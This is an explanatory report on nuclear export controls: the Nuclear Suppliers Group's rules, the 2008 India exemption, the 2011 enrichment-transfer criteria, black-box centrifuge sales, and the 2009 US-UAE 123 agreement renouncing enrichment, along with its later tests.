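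The group has 48 member governments, according to its slides for the 2026 NPT review conference (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). They meet in a plenary once a year and decide by consensus, so any member can block a change. Each government applies the guidelines through its own export laws and decides its own licences. Members notify one another when they refuse a dual-use export, so that a buyer cannot simply try the next country. They should also consult on sensitive nuclear sales, but only "as each deems appropriate". *The Revised Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines* (Viski, 2012) notes that a member that ignores the guidelines faces no formal consequences.

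The most important condition, in paragraph 4 of Part 1, dates from 1992. Suppliers should sell listed nuclear goods to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, which exporters call "full-scope safeguards". The buyer must also promise that if the agreement ends, it will accept IAEA safeguards on the goods and on whatever it produces with them. If the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards and the buyer refuses a substitute, the supplier may ask for the goods back. Non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT need such an agreement anyway, so the rule mainly shuts out India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty.

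The rule has two exceptions. A supplier may sell what it considers essential for the safe operation of an existing plant, and it may honour contracts that predate the rule or its own membership. Members have interpreted both broadly. China, which joined in 2004, has used the exception for old contracts to keep building reactors in Pakistan, a justification several other members dispute. In 2001 Russia cited safety when it sent 57 tons of fuel to India's Tarapur power station. The other members had understood the safety exception to be meant for preventing an imminent radiological disaster. They protested but could not stop the shipment, and Russia used the same argument for another shipment in 2006.

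### Exempting India

In July 2005 US President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to negotiate a civil nuclear deal. The deal required an exemption from US law, which Congress granted in 2006, and one from the NSG's rules, which needed the consent of all 45 governments then in the group.

The members gave it on 6 September 2008. Suppliers could now sell India reactors, fuel and related technology for civil plants under IAEA safeguards, although India still had no comprehensive safeguards agreement. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to agree. They had wanted trade to stop automatically if India tested another weapon, and settled for a provision on consultations. India, for its part, had pledged to:

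- separate its civil nuclear plants from its military ones, in stages, and place the civil ones under IAEA safeguards;
- sign an additional protocol for the civil plants;
- refrain from transferring enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lack it;
- control its nuclear exports by law and follow the NSG's guidelines;
- continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons.

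India promised not to transfer enrichment technology to countries that did not already have it. The United States had been urging the NSG's own members to accept the same rule since 2004, without success.

None of the pledges touched India's weapons programme. India chose which plants to call civil, and under its 2006 plan 14 of its 22 conventional power reactors, including some still under construction, would be under safeguards by 2014. The other eight stayed outside, as did its fast breeder reactors, which are well suited to making plutonium. Critics objected that imported fuel for the civil reactors would free India's scarce domestic uranium for bombs. Supporters, among them Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, thought it better to have inspectors in more Indian reactors and India inside the export rules than to continue an isolation that had not stopped it from building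 weapons. That argument is reasonable on safeguards grounds, but the exception was much harder to explain to states that had given up nuclear weapons partly to obtain nuclear trade, which India could now have while keeping its weapons.

India's protocol contains very little. Two days after the exemption, the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission wrote to the IAEA to set out the elements it should include, and India confirmed them in February 2009. *The Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements and of Additional Protocols* (IAEA, 2009) contains the resulting draft. It requires India to report its larger exports of uranium and thorium once a year and its exports of listed nuclear equipment every quarter. India must also give inspectors long-term visas and let them communicate freely with IAEA headquarters. The draft does not give inspectors complementary access or require India to describe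 its nuclear sites, research, workshops or mines. A clause that India requested bars the IAEA from interfering with any activity outside India's safeguards agreement.

The IAEA may ask India to clarify its export reports, but only where this helps safeguards in a state that has accepted them on all its nuclear material. India's protocol helps inspectors find hidden plants in the countries that buy from India, while a standard protocol helps them find hidden plants in the country that signs it. This makes some sense, because India openly keeps military plants outside safeguards, so a search for undeclared work there would have little point. But a supplier that took the "additional protocol" among India's pledges to be the standard one would have been mistaken. India's protocol entered into force in July 2014.

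The exemption did not loosen the rules on enrichment and reprocessing transfers. Hibbs (2011), in *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade*, quotes its proviso that "transfers of sensitive exports remain subject to paragraphs 6 and 7" of the guidelines, and reports that the group told India in 2008 that it meant to tighten those paragraphs. McGoldrick, who had negotiated nuclear agreements for the US government, still found a gap in the guidelines. The early guidelines required a buyer of sensitive technology to put any copy of the plant under safeguards too. Members deleted that rule in 1992, when full-scope safeguards made it redundant. They did not restore it when they exempted India from full-scope safeguards in 2008, so for a time nothing in the guidelines specifically dealt with an unsafeguarded Indian copy of an imported plant.

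The commercial results for suppliers have been uneven. By Viski's account, Russia agreed in March 2010 to build 16 reactors and France agreed that December to build two, while the American agreement offered help towards reaching 25,000 megawatts of Indian nuclear capacity by 2020. India's capacity in 2020 was about 6,800 megawatts. Russia has since begun building four more reactors at Kudankulam, where it was already building two in 2008. By September 2026 no American company had sold India a reactor, although Washington had done most of the work to win the exemption. One obstacle was India's 2010 liability law, which let a plant's operator seek compensation from its suppliers after an accident.

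### The seven-year argument over enrichment

While the Bush administration was asking the NSG to relax its main rule for India, it was also asking the group to tighten its rules on enrichment. Viski traces the idea to Tarapur. In 2001 American officials feared that a supplier might use the safety exception to export something more dangerous than fuel, and suggested tighter rules for the most sensitive technology. The idea became a campaign after the discovery in 2003 that a network run by A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. On 11 February 2004 Bush proposed that NSG members refuse to sell enrichment or reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have a full-scale, functioning plant. Under his proposal, states that renounced both technologies would have reliable access to reactor fuel at a reasonable price.

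Nearly every other member rejected the ban. The Khan network was a weak argument for it, because the network sold technology that Pakistan had stolen from Dutch and German programmes in the 1970s. Since the NSG's formation, no member had openly sold such a plant to a country that lacked the technology. The ban would therefore have stopped a trade that barely existed, while permanently barring dozens of states that had kept all their promises from buying. Opponents included the Netherlands and Canada, both long-standing supporters of non-proliferation. Outside the group, the Non-Aligned Movement of developing countries told the IAEA's Board in 2009 that it rejected any attempt to discourage a peaceful technology because of its "alleged 'sensitivity'".

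In 2004 France proposed instead that suppliers list conditions and that any state that met them could buy. Canada soon produced a draft, and most members were willing to work with it. The United States held out until the spring of 2008, then accepted the approach with three conditions of its own. Suppliers would sell enrichment plants only as a "black box", so that the buyer could use the technology but not copy it. They would consider whether a sale might lead the buyer's neighbours to want enrichment plants too. And they would not sell the plants to a state that had already promised not to have them. This last condition was aimed at the two Koreas, which had made that promise in their joint declaration of 1992.

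By November 2008 negotiators had a "clean text", meaning a draft without brackets around disputed wording. It set out "objective" criteria that a buyer had to meet, such as NPT membership, and "subjective" ones that suppliers had to consider, such as regional stability and whether the buyer had a credible reason for wanting the plant. It took almost three more years to satisfy everyone. Spain and Switzerland, for example, wanted to be sure of access to Urenco's technology if they ever joined the British, Dutch and German company, whose centrifuges dominate the Western market.

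| Government | Objection | Outcome in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Argentina | The Additional Protocol as a condition | A regional inspection arrangement is acceptable "pending" a protocol |
| South Africa | Any condition beyond the NPT, especially a voluntary protocol | The protocol moves from the buyer's criteria to a separate instruction to suppliers |
| Turkey, Netherlands | Subjective tests that could exclude a state in good standing | A general reference to "any relevant factors" replaces the tests |
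| Canada | The black box, because it wanted to be able to buy centrifuges and improve them | The black box applies fully only to technology proven by the end of 2008 |
| Spain, Switzerland | The black box, if they joined Urenco | Partners in a joint enterprise may share technology |
| South Korea | No sales to states that had promised to forgo such plants | Negotiators dropped the condition |

Turkey blocked agreement at the 2009 plenary in Budapest. Its government feared that suppliers would count Turkey as part of an unstable region and refuse to supply it because of its neighbours' conduct. It also opposed the black box requirement. India, which was not a member, lobbied Russia, France and Germany before the 2010 plenary to delay a decision, because the draft would exclude states outside the NPT. Meanwhile the G8 countries, which included most of the potential sellers, agreed to apply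 the clean text among themselves. Turkey gave way early in 2011 after negotiators removed the tests it disliked. South Africa was the last holdout and agreed during the plenary at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, that June.

### The 2011 text, clause by clause

The guidelines before 2011 contained little about selling an enrichment or reprocessing plant. They stated that suppliers should "exercise restraint" and encourage the buyer to accept the supplier or several countries as partners, as an alternative to a purely national plant. They also stated that the buyer of an enrichment plant should agree not to enrich uranium above 20% without the supplier's consent.

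The new wording is in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011). Paragraph 6 still opens with "a policy of restraint", which should apply especially where more than one member has recently refused dual-use goods to organisations in the buyer's country. Under paragraph 6(a), suppliers should not authorise a transfer unless the buyer, at a minimum:

1. is a party to the NPT and fully complies with it;
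2. is not in serious breach of its safeguards agreement according to an IAEA report before the Board, is not under Board instructions to take further steps, and is not a state where the IAEA says it cannot apply safeguards;
3. follows the NSG's guidelines itself, and has reported to the UN Security Council that it has effective export controls;
4. has an agreement with the supplier that rules out explosive use, keeps safeguards on the goods permanently and controls their resale;
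5. has promised the supplier to protect the goods to agreed standards;
6. accepts the IAEA's safety standards and the international safety conventions.

The third criterion reflects how the technology had spread. A state that buys centrifuges may one day sell them, so it must first behave like a responsible exporter. The safeguards criterion stops excluding a state once the Board or the Security Council decides that there are adequate assurances about its programme.

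To cover factors that negotiators could not list, paragraph 6(b) says suppliers should consult the buyer to make sure that the plant is for peaceful purposes only, "taking into account at their national discretion, any relevant factors". This wording replaced the tests that Turkey had opposed. Hibbs judges that the change makes no difference in substance, because a government can still refuse a sale if it thinks the region is unstable. Paragraph 4 already let suppliers add their own conditions. Turkey won the removal of wording that other governments could have cited against it.

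Under the inspection rule in paragraph 6(c), suppliers should authorise a transfer only when the buyer has brought into force a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol on the standard model. "Pending this", the buyer may instead be implementing "appropriate safeguards agreements", including a regional system of accounting and control that the IAEA's Board has approved. The clean text had made the protocol a requirement for the buyer, with a regional arrangement as an equal alternative. In the final text, suppliers should insist on the protocol, and the alternative sounds temporary. Under the rest of paragraph 6, suppliers should consult other members about the non-proliferation terms before transfers begin, and should still encourage multinational plants.

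Paragraph 7 applies only to enrichment. Under its opening provision, all states that meet the criteria in paragraph 6 "are eligible" for enrichment plants, equipment and technology. This was a concession to states that had feared a permanent division into owners and customers. The conditions in the rest of the paragraph may not "abrogate the rights" of eligible states. Under the 2004 proposal, by contrast, no newcomer could have qualified. Suppliers are still not obliged to sell to eligible states, and 6(b) gives each supplier enough discretion to decline.

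Under the 2011 criteria, suppliers should seek a legally binding promise that neither the plant nor any copy of it will produce uranium enriched above 20%, and should, as far as practicable, design the plant so that it cannot. The old rule allowed higher levels with the supplier's consent, but the new one has no such exception, although suppliers need only "seek" the promise. Enriching uranium to 20% takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so the limit alone gives little protection against a buyer that breaks its promise.

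Under 7(b), the black box applies to enrichment technology that had produced uranium on a significant scale by 31 December 2008. Suppliers should avoid handing over the know-how to design and manufacture the equipment, and should seek terms that do not let the buyer replicate the plant, but they may share what regulators and safe operation require. Under 7(c), Canada's compromise, companies and states may develop newer technologies together, but the black box should apply before anyone deploys a prototype, unless the supplier proposes an equivalent arrangement and consults the group. Members review these terms every five years. Under 7(d), partners in a joint enrichment enterprise may share know-how among themselves. Under the last two clauses, the parties should bring in the IAEA before construction, so that the plant is easy to inspect, and suppliers should satisfy themselves that the buyer's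 security is at least as good as their own.

### How a black box transfer works

Under a black-box arrangement, the supplier sells the use of an enrichment plant without revealing how to build one. It makes the centrifuges at home and ships them finished, and its own cleared staff usually install and repair them. The buyer runs the plant and owns the enriched uranium, but never sees the drawings, the material specifications or the methods for making the rotors, which are the hardest part to copy.

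Supplying centrifuges without sharing their design was already normal commercial practice by 2011, which probably made the condition easier to accept. Urenco built a plant in the United States on these terms, and Russia supplied centrifuges to China. The French company Areva went furthest, buying half of the joint venture that makes Urenco's centrifuges and using them in its plant in southern France, but the agreement gave it no access to the classified design.

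All three buyers were nuclear-weapon states that had long known how to enrich uranium and had little reason to steal a design. McGoldrick doubts that the arrangement would suit every buyer. At the American plant, the US nuclear regulator reviews the arrangements, and the people with access to the design are Urenco employees who hold US citizenship. Few other countries could reproduce those conditions. The method also doesn't suit every technology. A laser enrichment process that an Australian company, Silex, transferred to General Electric needs constant attention from its operators, so the supplier can hardly keep them from learning how it works.

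A black box slows the spread of knowledge, but it does not by itself stop the owner from misusing the centrifuges. A government that expels the supplier's staff still has a working plant, and could try to feed low-enriched uranium back through it to enrich it further. The supplier can withhold spare parts and replacement centrifuges, which would put strong pressure on the government over several years but little over the few months that a rush to build a bomb might take. The 2011 text therefore combines the black box with safeguards and a 20% enrichment ceiling.

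### Brazil, India and the UAE under the criteria

| Condition | Brazil | India | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party to the NPT | Yes | No | Yes |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | Yes, jointly with Argentina | No, only the plants it lists as civil | Yes |
| Standard Additional Protocol | No, but the regional alternative applies | No, it has a reduced one | Yes |
| Can a supplier sell it enrichment technology under the guidelines? | Probably | No | Yes, if it also meets the other criteria |

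Brazil already enriches uranium. Hibbs reports that officials from many supplier states agreed with Brazil that it could receive enrichment technology without a protocol. An individual supplier could still require one before delivery. Hibbs thought that, for an indefinite period, any holder of the technology was unlikely to sell it to Brazil or Argentina, so eligibility has mattered more to Brazil as recognition of its standing than as a chance to buy.

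India fails several of the criteria. In 2011 it also did not satisfy the opening words of paragraph 6, because more than one member had recently refused dual-use exports to Indian organisations. By Viski's account, it was the only country that had clearly said it wanted to import enrichment or reprocessing technology from an NSG member. It was less clear how firmly the suppliers would hold to the criteria. The US State Department repeated its commitment to "full" nuclear cooperation, but two of its senior officials had told the Senate in 2005 that this did not include enrichment or reprocessing technology. The French foreign minister, Alain Juppé, said in October 2011 that the new rules would not prevent France from exporting the technology to India, although French officials had earlier indicated that French industry would not do so.

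The UAE promised the United States in 2009 that it would not enrich or reprocess, but the NSG guidelines take no account of such promises because negotiators dropped that condition to satisfy South Korea. Another supplier could therefore sell the UAE an enrichment plant without departing from the NSG's criteria. The obstacle is the UAE's agreement with the United States, which only the United States has standing to enforce.

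### Whether neighbours' inspections can replace a protocol

Brazil and Argentina ran rival nuclear programmes in the 1970s and 1980s, including enrichment plants outside safeguards. In 1991, before either had joined the NPT, they set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). It keeps a common system of accounts for both countries' nuclear material, and each country's inspectors check the other's plants. In December 1991 the two governments, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement, under which ABACC and the IAEA inspect together. The agreement is in effect a comprehensive safeguards agreement with an additional set of inspectors.

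Four days after the Noordwijk plenary, ABACC announced that the NSG had recognised the Quadripartite Agreement as "an alternative criterion to the Additional Protocol". Several NSG governments and IAEA officials had resisted that reading because they feared that a blanket exemption for Argentina and Brazil would weaken the IAEA's case for the protocol elsewhere.

Jonas and colleagues side with the critics on the comparison. The Quadripartite Agreement gives inspectors no complementary access, so the IAEA draws only its narrower conclusion for Brazil and Argentina. The two instruments have different purposes, and ABACC's deals with undeclared plants only indirectly, through the trust it has built between two neighbours. All the same, they defend the NSG's decision. Both countries already had enrichment and reprocessing technology, and no problem had come up in the history of the arrangement.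 They read "pending this" as an expression of hope that the two will eventually sign protocols, or at least adopt their main elements, and they do not expect suppliers to extend the same confidence to a new regional scheme without that record. (One of them, Richard Goorevich, chaired the NSG's Consultative Group, so this is a view from inside the negotiations.)

Their first point is sound, since a sale gives little new capability to a state that can already enrich. The clean record is weaker evidence, because ABACC's inspectors also see only declared plants. Still, a neighbour and former rival may watch more closely than a distant agency and have better sources of its own, which adds some assurance.

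The phrase "pending this" sets no deadline, and neither Argentina nor Brazil had a protocol in force by September 2026. Hibbs reported in 2011 that Argentina had no real difficulty with signing but was waiting out of consideration for Brazil, where the Ministry of Defence led the opposition to it. At Noordwijk, Brazil agreed to keep discussing whether to make the protocol a condition for all nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. Fifteen years later, the group's outline of its guidelines still gives comprehensive safeguards as the general condition of supply.

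### Changes since 2011

The criteria appear to have changed little. In 2024 members endorsed a five-year review of enrichment technology and commercial practice, which found no need to change the arrangements in paragraph 7(c). The changes the group's chair reported for 2023 to 2025 were to the control lists, and the IAEA published the consolidated versions on 21 April 2026. In 2025, for instance, members adjusted the temperature range for controlled turboexpanders, which are gas-cooling machines.

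India has tried to join the NSG, which was formed in response to India's nuclear test. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that members have rejected every application from India and Pakistan because neither belongs to the NPT. The United States backed Indian membership from November 2010, but other governments worried that India, as a member, would use the consensus rule to block tighter controls. Membership would not have let India buy an enrichment plant. India would have had to write the NSG's guidelines into its own law, including the criterion that excludes states outside the NPT from enrichment transfers.

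## The United Arab Emirates, 2009: giving up enrichment by treaty

On 21 May 2009 the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a likely new buyer of reactors, signed a 123 agreement in which it promised not to have an enrichment plant. It was the first American partner to make that promise, and it did so while the NSG's members were arguing over who might buy such a plant. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009) contains the text and the papers that the Obama administration sent to Congress.

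### A policy first

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, led by oil-rich Abu Dhabi. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-proliferation group, it joined five other Gulf monarchies in 2006 in asking their common secretariat to study nuclear technology. *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation* (Blanchard and Kerr, 2009) gives the government's reasons for wanting nuclear power. Officials expected electricity demand to grow by 9% a year, which would require 40 gigawatts of capacity by 2020, up from 16. They thought gas would run short, burning oil would cost export revenue, and solar and wind could meet only 6 or 7% of peak demand. The foreign minister denied that the programme was a response to Iran's.

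In April 2008 the UAE published a policy paper with seven commitments. In the sixth, it renounced domestic enrichment and reprocessing in favour of long-term contracts for foreign fuel. It hoped to create "a new model" for states without nuclear weapons that wanted nuclear power. A day later the UAE and the United States signed a non-binding memorandum that affirmed the renunciation. In August the UAE pledged $10 million towards an international fuel bank, a reserve under IAEA control for states whose suppliers cut them off.

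The UAE gave up little at that point, because an enrichment plant of its own was a distant prospect. It had no nuclear material and no fuel-cycle plants, and the State Department found virtually no nuclear science or technology in the country. The government intended to hire a foreign consortium to build, run and partly own the first reactors while Emirati staff learned the work.

The UAE also had to repair its reputation as a smuggling route. A.Q. Khan's network had sold nuclear components through a Dubai company, and billions of dollars' worth of goods reached Iran through Emirati ports. Daragahi's *U.S., UAE reach nuclear agreement* reported that in December 2008 the arms control expert David Albright likened the country to a "nuclear smugglers' hub". Representative Ileana Ros-Lehtinen introduced a bill that would have required the White House to verify, before any nuclear technology went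 to the UAE, that banned goods had not passed through the country to Iran for at least a year. Giving up enrichment did nothing about smuggling, but it probably made the sale of reactors much easier to defend in Congress.

### Two signatures, four months apart

Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice signed a first version of the agreement on 15 January 2009, in the last week of the Bush presidency. *Memorandum on Proposed Agreement for Cooperation* (Bush, 2009) dealt with the presidential determination the same day. The agreement did not explicitly prohibit enrichment, although World Nuclear News' *USA signs 123 Agreement with UAE* described its terms as stopping the UAE from enriching uranium. The Obama administration did not send it to Congress. The two governments reopened the agreement, and in April Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Energy Secretary Steven Chu told the President that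 the main purpose had been to add an explicit prohibition.

Views of the agreement changed after its text was revised. The Washington Institute (2009) had described the January version, like the previous year's deal with India, as part of a shift away from decades of policy dominated by fear of proliferation. In May, Obama presented the new version to Congress as a potential model for the region, because Article 7 would make the UAE's policy a legal obligation to the United States.

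Congress let the review period run out on 17 October 2009 without blocking the agreement. Earlier that month the UAE had adopted Federal Law No. 6, which prohibits enrichment and reprocessing and creates a nuclear regulator. The agreement entered into force on 17 December. In 20 months the renunciation had gone from a policy paper to a national law and a treaty obligation. The UAE's rulers could revise the policy and the law on their own, but they need US consent to change the treaty obligation.

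NTI, which had proposed the fuel bank to which the UAE had pledged money, credited the agreement's strength largely to policies the UAE had already adopted. The order of events supports that judgement, since the UAE offered to give up enrichment before American negotiators made the commitment binding. Making an existing offer binding is much easier than extracting a concession from a government that wants to enrich.

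The result went beyond the nine criteria of Section 123 in several places:

| Subject | What Section 123 demands | What the UAE accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment and reprocessing | American approval where American goods or material are involved | None on its territory, whatever the origin of the material |
| Inspections | Comprehensive safeguards | The same, with an Additional Protocol in force before the first export licence |
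| Taking goods back | After a nuclear explosion or the end of the safeguards agreement | Also after a material violation of the main controls |
| Removing plutonium or enriched uranium | No requirement | The United States may insist on it in exceptional circumstances |
| Terms for neighbours | No requirement | No better than the UAE's, with a right to consultations |

The last two rows follow an American agreement with Egypt from 1981.

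### What Article 7 forbids

Under Article 7 the UAE "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory" or engage in activities there relating to enrichment or reprocessing. The definition covers plants for enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water production and making fuel that contains plutonium. The ban on activities also covers laboratory work. The article also bars the UAE from altering plutonium, uranium-233, highly enriched uranium or used fuel, except that it may irradiate them, as a reactor does, and may examine used fuel if the United States agrees.

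The article applies to all nuclear material, so it closes a gap in the usual consent right. The UAE also accepted the consent right, in Article 6, but that right covers only material with some American connection.

The ban applies only inside the UAE, so Article 7 does not prevent the country from buying a share in an enrichment company abroad or having its fuel enriched there. The ban also does not change the UAE's legal position on the NPT. Under Article 12, nothing in the agreement affects the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and another passage refers to the UAE's "voluntary decision" to forgo the two technologies. This wording makes the promise easier to defend at home, because an Emirati minister can say that the country kept its right and chose not to use it.

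The agreement's 30-year term ends in December 2039, but the promise not to enrich may last much longer. Article 7, which contains the promise, stays in effect as long as any material or equipment covered by the agreement remains in the country, unless both governments agree that it is no longer useful for nuclear purposes. The covered material includes spent fuel made from American uranium.

### Inspections first, licences second

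The UAE had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 2003, but also a small quantities protocol, which it could have kept until it held more than a kilogram of plutonium or enriched uranium. This would have let it build much of a power station under very light scrutiny. The UAE and the United States removed that option in the Agreed Minute, an annex to their 2009 cooperation agreement with the same legal force as its articles. The UAE had to end the small quantities protocol and bring an Additional Protocol into force before the United States licensed any export under the cooperation agreement.

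No earlier American agreement had made exports conditional on the partner's Additional Protocol being in force. This gave the UAE a reason to go beyond signing the protocol, because it wanted the exports and a signature would not have been enough to get them. The IAEA's Board approved the UAE's protocol in March 2009, and it entered into force on 20 December 2010, a year after the 123 agreement did.

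If the IAEA stops applying safeguards for any reason, the two governments must set up an equivalent system. Until they do, American officials may review plant designs, require records and send inspectors acceptable to the UAE. Another government that the UAE approves may join them. Such a fallback would have been useful in Iran, where nobody took over when the IAEA withdrew in 2025, though it works only if the host country still lets inspectors in.

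### What the United States may do after a breach

If the UAE materially violates Article 7, or any of the articles on storage, resale, consent, security, peaceful use and safeguards, the United States may stop cooperating, end the agreement on 90 days' notice, and demand the return of what it supplied, along with the plutonium and enriched uranium made from it. It must first consider whether the violation was deliberate, and if it wasn't, should give the UAE time to correct it. The United States must pay fair market value for whatever it takes back.

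Even without a breach, the United States may require the UAE to send plutonium or enriched uranium covered by the agreement to America or an agreed third country if "exceptional circumstances of concern" from a non-proliferation standpoint make this necessary. This would let Washington act if it feared a change of government or a war.

These rights would be hard to use against a country that gets much of its electricity from those plants. A threat to stop supplying fuel and spare parts is more believable than a threat to dismantle a reactor.

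### What the UAE received

The UAE gained legal access to American reactors, components and low-enriched fuel. The United States undertook to "endeavor" to ensure a reliable fuel supply but did not guarantee one. American agreements limit a partner's stock of enriched uranium to what its reactors need. In applying that limit here, the two sides must consider that the UAE cannot make its own enriched uranium, which gives the country an argument for keeping a larger reserve.

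The UAE also received advance consent to send spent fuel to France or Britain for storage or reprocessing, though the separated plutonium may not come back without further American approval. It had asked for this consent, arguing that giving up reprocessing left it with one fewer way to deal with its waste. The State Department accepted the argument and saw a benefit in moving spent fuel out of the Middle East. This was an easier concession than the one to Japan in 1988, which also covered the return of separated plutonium.

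In the Agreed Minute, the United States also promised not to withhold consent in order to gain a commercial advantage. The U.S. Department of Energy and the Emirati foreign ministry later added an arrangement for exchanging technical information.

Political standing may have mattered as much as any of this. In a statement at the signing, Emirati officials described a programme "peaceful by design" and claimed support from governments, non-proliferation experts and industry (UAE Embassy, *President Obama advances US-UAE Bilateral Nuclear Energy Agreement*, 2009). Months earlier, much of the discussion in Washington had been about smuggling through Dubai.

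### Barakah

Within weeks of the agreement taking effect, the UAE hired a South Korean group led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation to build its reactors. The December 2010 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation* records an order for four APR1400 reactors at Barakah, on Abu Dhabi's western coast, with $10 billion in financing from South Korea's export bank. American companies had hoped for the contract, and the UAE's ambassador had said in May that his country wanted to consider them seriously, but they got supporting roles. The first head of the Emirati regulator was William Travers, formerly of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

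Choosing a Korean builder did not free the UAE from the American conditions. Mills (2026), in *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal*, calls the American agreement essential to the Korean project because the reactor contains American technology. South Korea had developed the design from an American one, and American firms supplied some of the equipment.

The UAE had planned to open the first reactor in 2017 and all four by 2020. The first started up in August 2020 and entered commercial operation in April 2021. The others followed in March 2022, February 2023 and September 2024. The UAE Embassy (2025) puts the plant's annual output at 40 terawatt-hours, about a quarter of the country's electricity. It also claims that the plant came fully online eight years after breaking ground, but construction began in 2012, so only the first reactor had started up by then. The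 fourth took twelve years.

The fuel policy has worked so far. In 2012 the operator signed contracts worth about $3 billion with six companies, including American, French and Russian suppliers, so it does not depend on a single government. The greatest risk to the plant may be physical attack. Mills reports that an Iranian drone was launched towards Barakah in May 2026.

The IAEA's Board has never found the UAE in breach of its safeguards agreement. Reactors like those at Barakah are also relatively easy to inspect, because the operator has to shut them down and open them to remove fuel, and inspectors can count the fuel assemblies and watch the storage pools with cameras. But the IAEA does not normally publish its findings on individual states, so outsiders know mainly that it has raised no alarm. Because the UAE never had centrifuges, its clean record is also only modest evidence that it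 would keep its promise not to enrich uranium if the government came to want them.

### How a breach would come to light

The IAEA does not enforce Article 7, so only the United States could act on a breach. The agency checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, and it would not object if the UAE declared an enrichment plant and opened it to inspectors.

American officials still depend on IAEA inspectors, whose rights under the Additional Protocol extend to centrifuge workshops and enrichment research. On request, the UAE will authorise the agency to share information with the United States on how safeguards under the agreement are working. American intelligence agencies also have their own sources.

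A complete ban is also simpler to check than a limit. Inspectors at an enrichment plant in Brazil have to measure what it produces and account for the material, whereas in the UAE the plant's existence would itself be a violation. If Holdren's estimates for a 1,000-megawatt reactor are scaled up to Barakah's 5,600 megawatts, a plant able to fuel the station would need about 16,000 modern centrifuges. The same plant, if used for weapons, could produce enough uranium each year for more than 80 bombs of the simplest design. Without such a plant, the UAE would have to build one secretly or import one, and either would take years and risk discovery.

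The promise is therefore more likely to fail openly, with Emirati leaders deciding that it no longer suits them. An early warning came in 2015, when the nuclear deal with Iran let Tehran keep a limited enrichment programme. Ed Royce, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba had told him the UAE no longer felt bound by its agreement. The embassy replied that the government had not formally changed its position, and the UAE went on building Barakah without enriching. But if Royce's account is right, the ambassador thought it unfair that Iran, an adversary of the United States, could keep enrichment when the UAE, a friend, had given it up.

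### If a neighbour gets better terms

The UAE had tried to protect itself against this kind of unfairness, at least where the United States was the supplier. In the Agreed Minute, the United States confirms that the UAE's terms shall be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those in US civil nuclear agreements with other non-nuclear-weapon states in the region. The 2015 Iran deal could not trigger this clause because it was not a US civil nuclear agreement of that kind.

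*Pride and pragmatism* (Carty, 2014) describes the clause as an American commitment not to offer better terms elsewhere in the region. The clause's first sentence reads that way, but the remedy is much weaker. If a neighbour gets better terms, the UAE may ask for full details, which Washington must provide only as far as its own laws and its agreement with the neighbour allow. The UAE may then ask for consultations about "the possibility of amending" its own agreement to restore equality. The clause goes no further, and any amendment needs American consent and a new review by Congress.

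The UAE also could not treat better terms for a neighbour as a breach that frees it from Article 7. The right to end the agreement after a violation applies only to listed articles on safeguards, peaceful use and similar controls, and the equal-terms clause is not one of them. Emirati lawyers could argue from general treaty law that a serious American breach released their country, but that argument would go against the agreement's own rules on termination.

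The US-Saudi agreement of July 2026 looks like the event the clause was written for, because Saudi Arabia does not renounce enrichment or have to adopt the Additional Protocol. President Trump suggested otherwise in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *A pact, then a spanner*, writing that there would be no enrichment and likening the deal to what "Iran and UAE (and others) already have". But the text sent to Congress in August contains a possible path to enrichment. American officials could still argue that they have granted nothing yet, because a joint study must come first. That argument is weak, since the UAE has given up the option that Saudi Arabia keeps.

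The better objection for now is that Congress is still reviewing the Saudi agreement. Until it enters into force, it is hard to argue that Washington has "accorded" anyone better terms. Once it does, the UAE can ask for details. However, *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that two confidential side letters accompany the deal, and Washington may not be free to disclose their contents. Egypt, whose 1981 agreement has a similar clause, could ask as well.

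There is no clear public sign that the UAE plans to request a revision. In *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, published on 9 September, Menton (2026) notes that the UAE's agreement permits revision in these circumstances but mentions no Emirati request. In May 2025, while the Saudi talks were under way, the UAE embassy still advertised the 123 agreement as a "Gold Standard". A private request could go unreported, since the clause does not require either side to announce one.

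The UAE has good reasons to leave Article 7 unchanged. It buys its fuel without trouble, its own law forbids enrichment, and an enrichment plant would alarm Iran, just across the Gulf. It might prefer to keep the clause in reserve and trade it for something else. That calculation would change if Saudi Arabia actually began enriching uranium, because the UAE would then be losing regional standing as well as money by not enriching.

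### Where "gold standard" came from

On 15 December 2008, Otaiba told the Emirati state news agency that the agreement should be "lauded as the gold standard of nuclear cooperation agreements". Article 7 did not yet exist, and he was praising the openness of his country's programme. The embassy used the phrase in much the same way in May 2009. State Department officials later took it up, and it became a test for other countries. American officials often get the credit for the phrase, and Beese (2015), in a master's thesis, attributes it to the Obama administration, which had not yet taken office when Otaiba used it.

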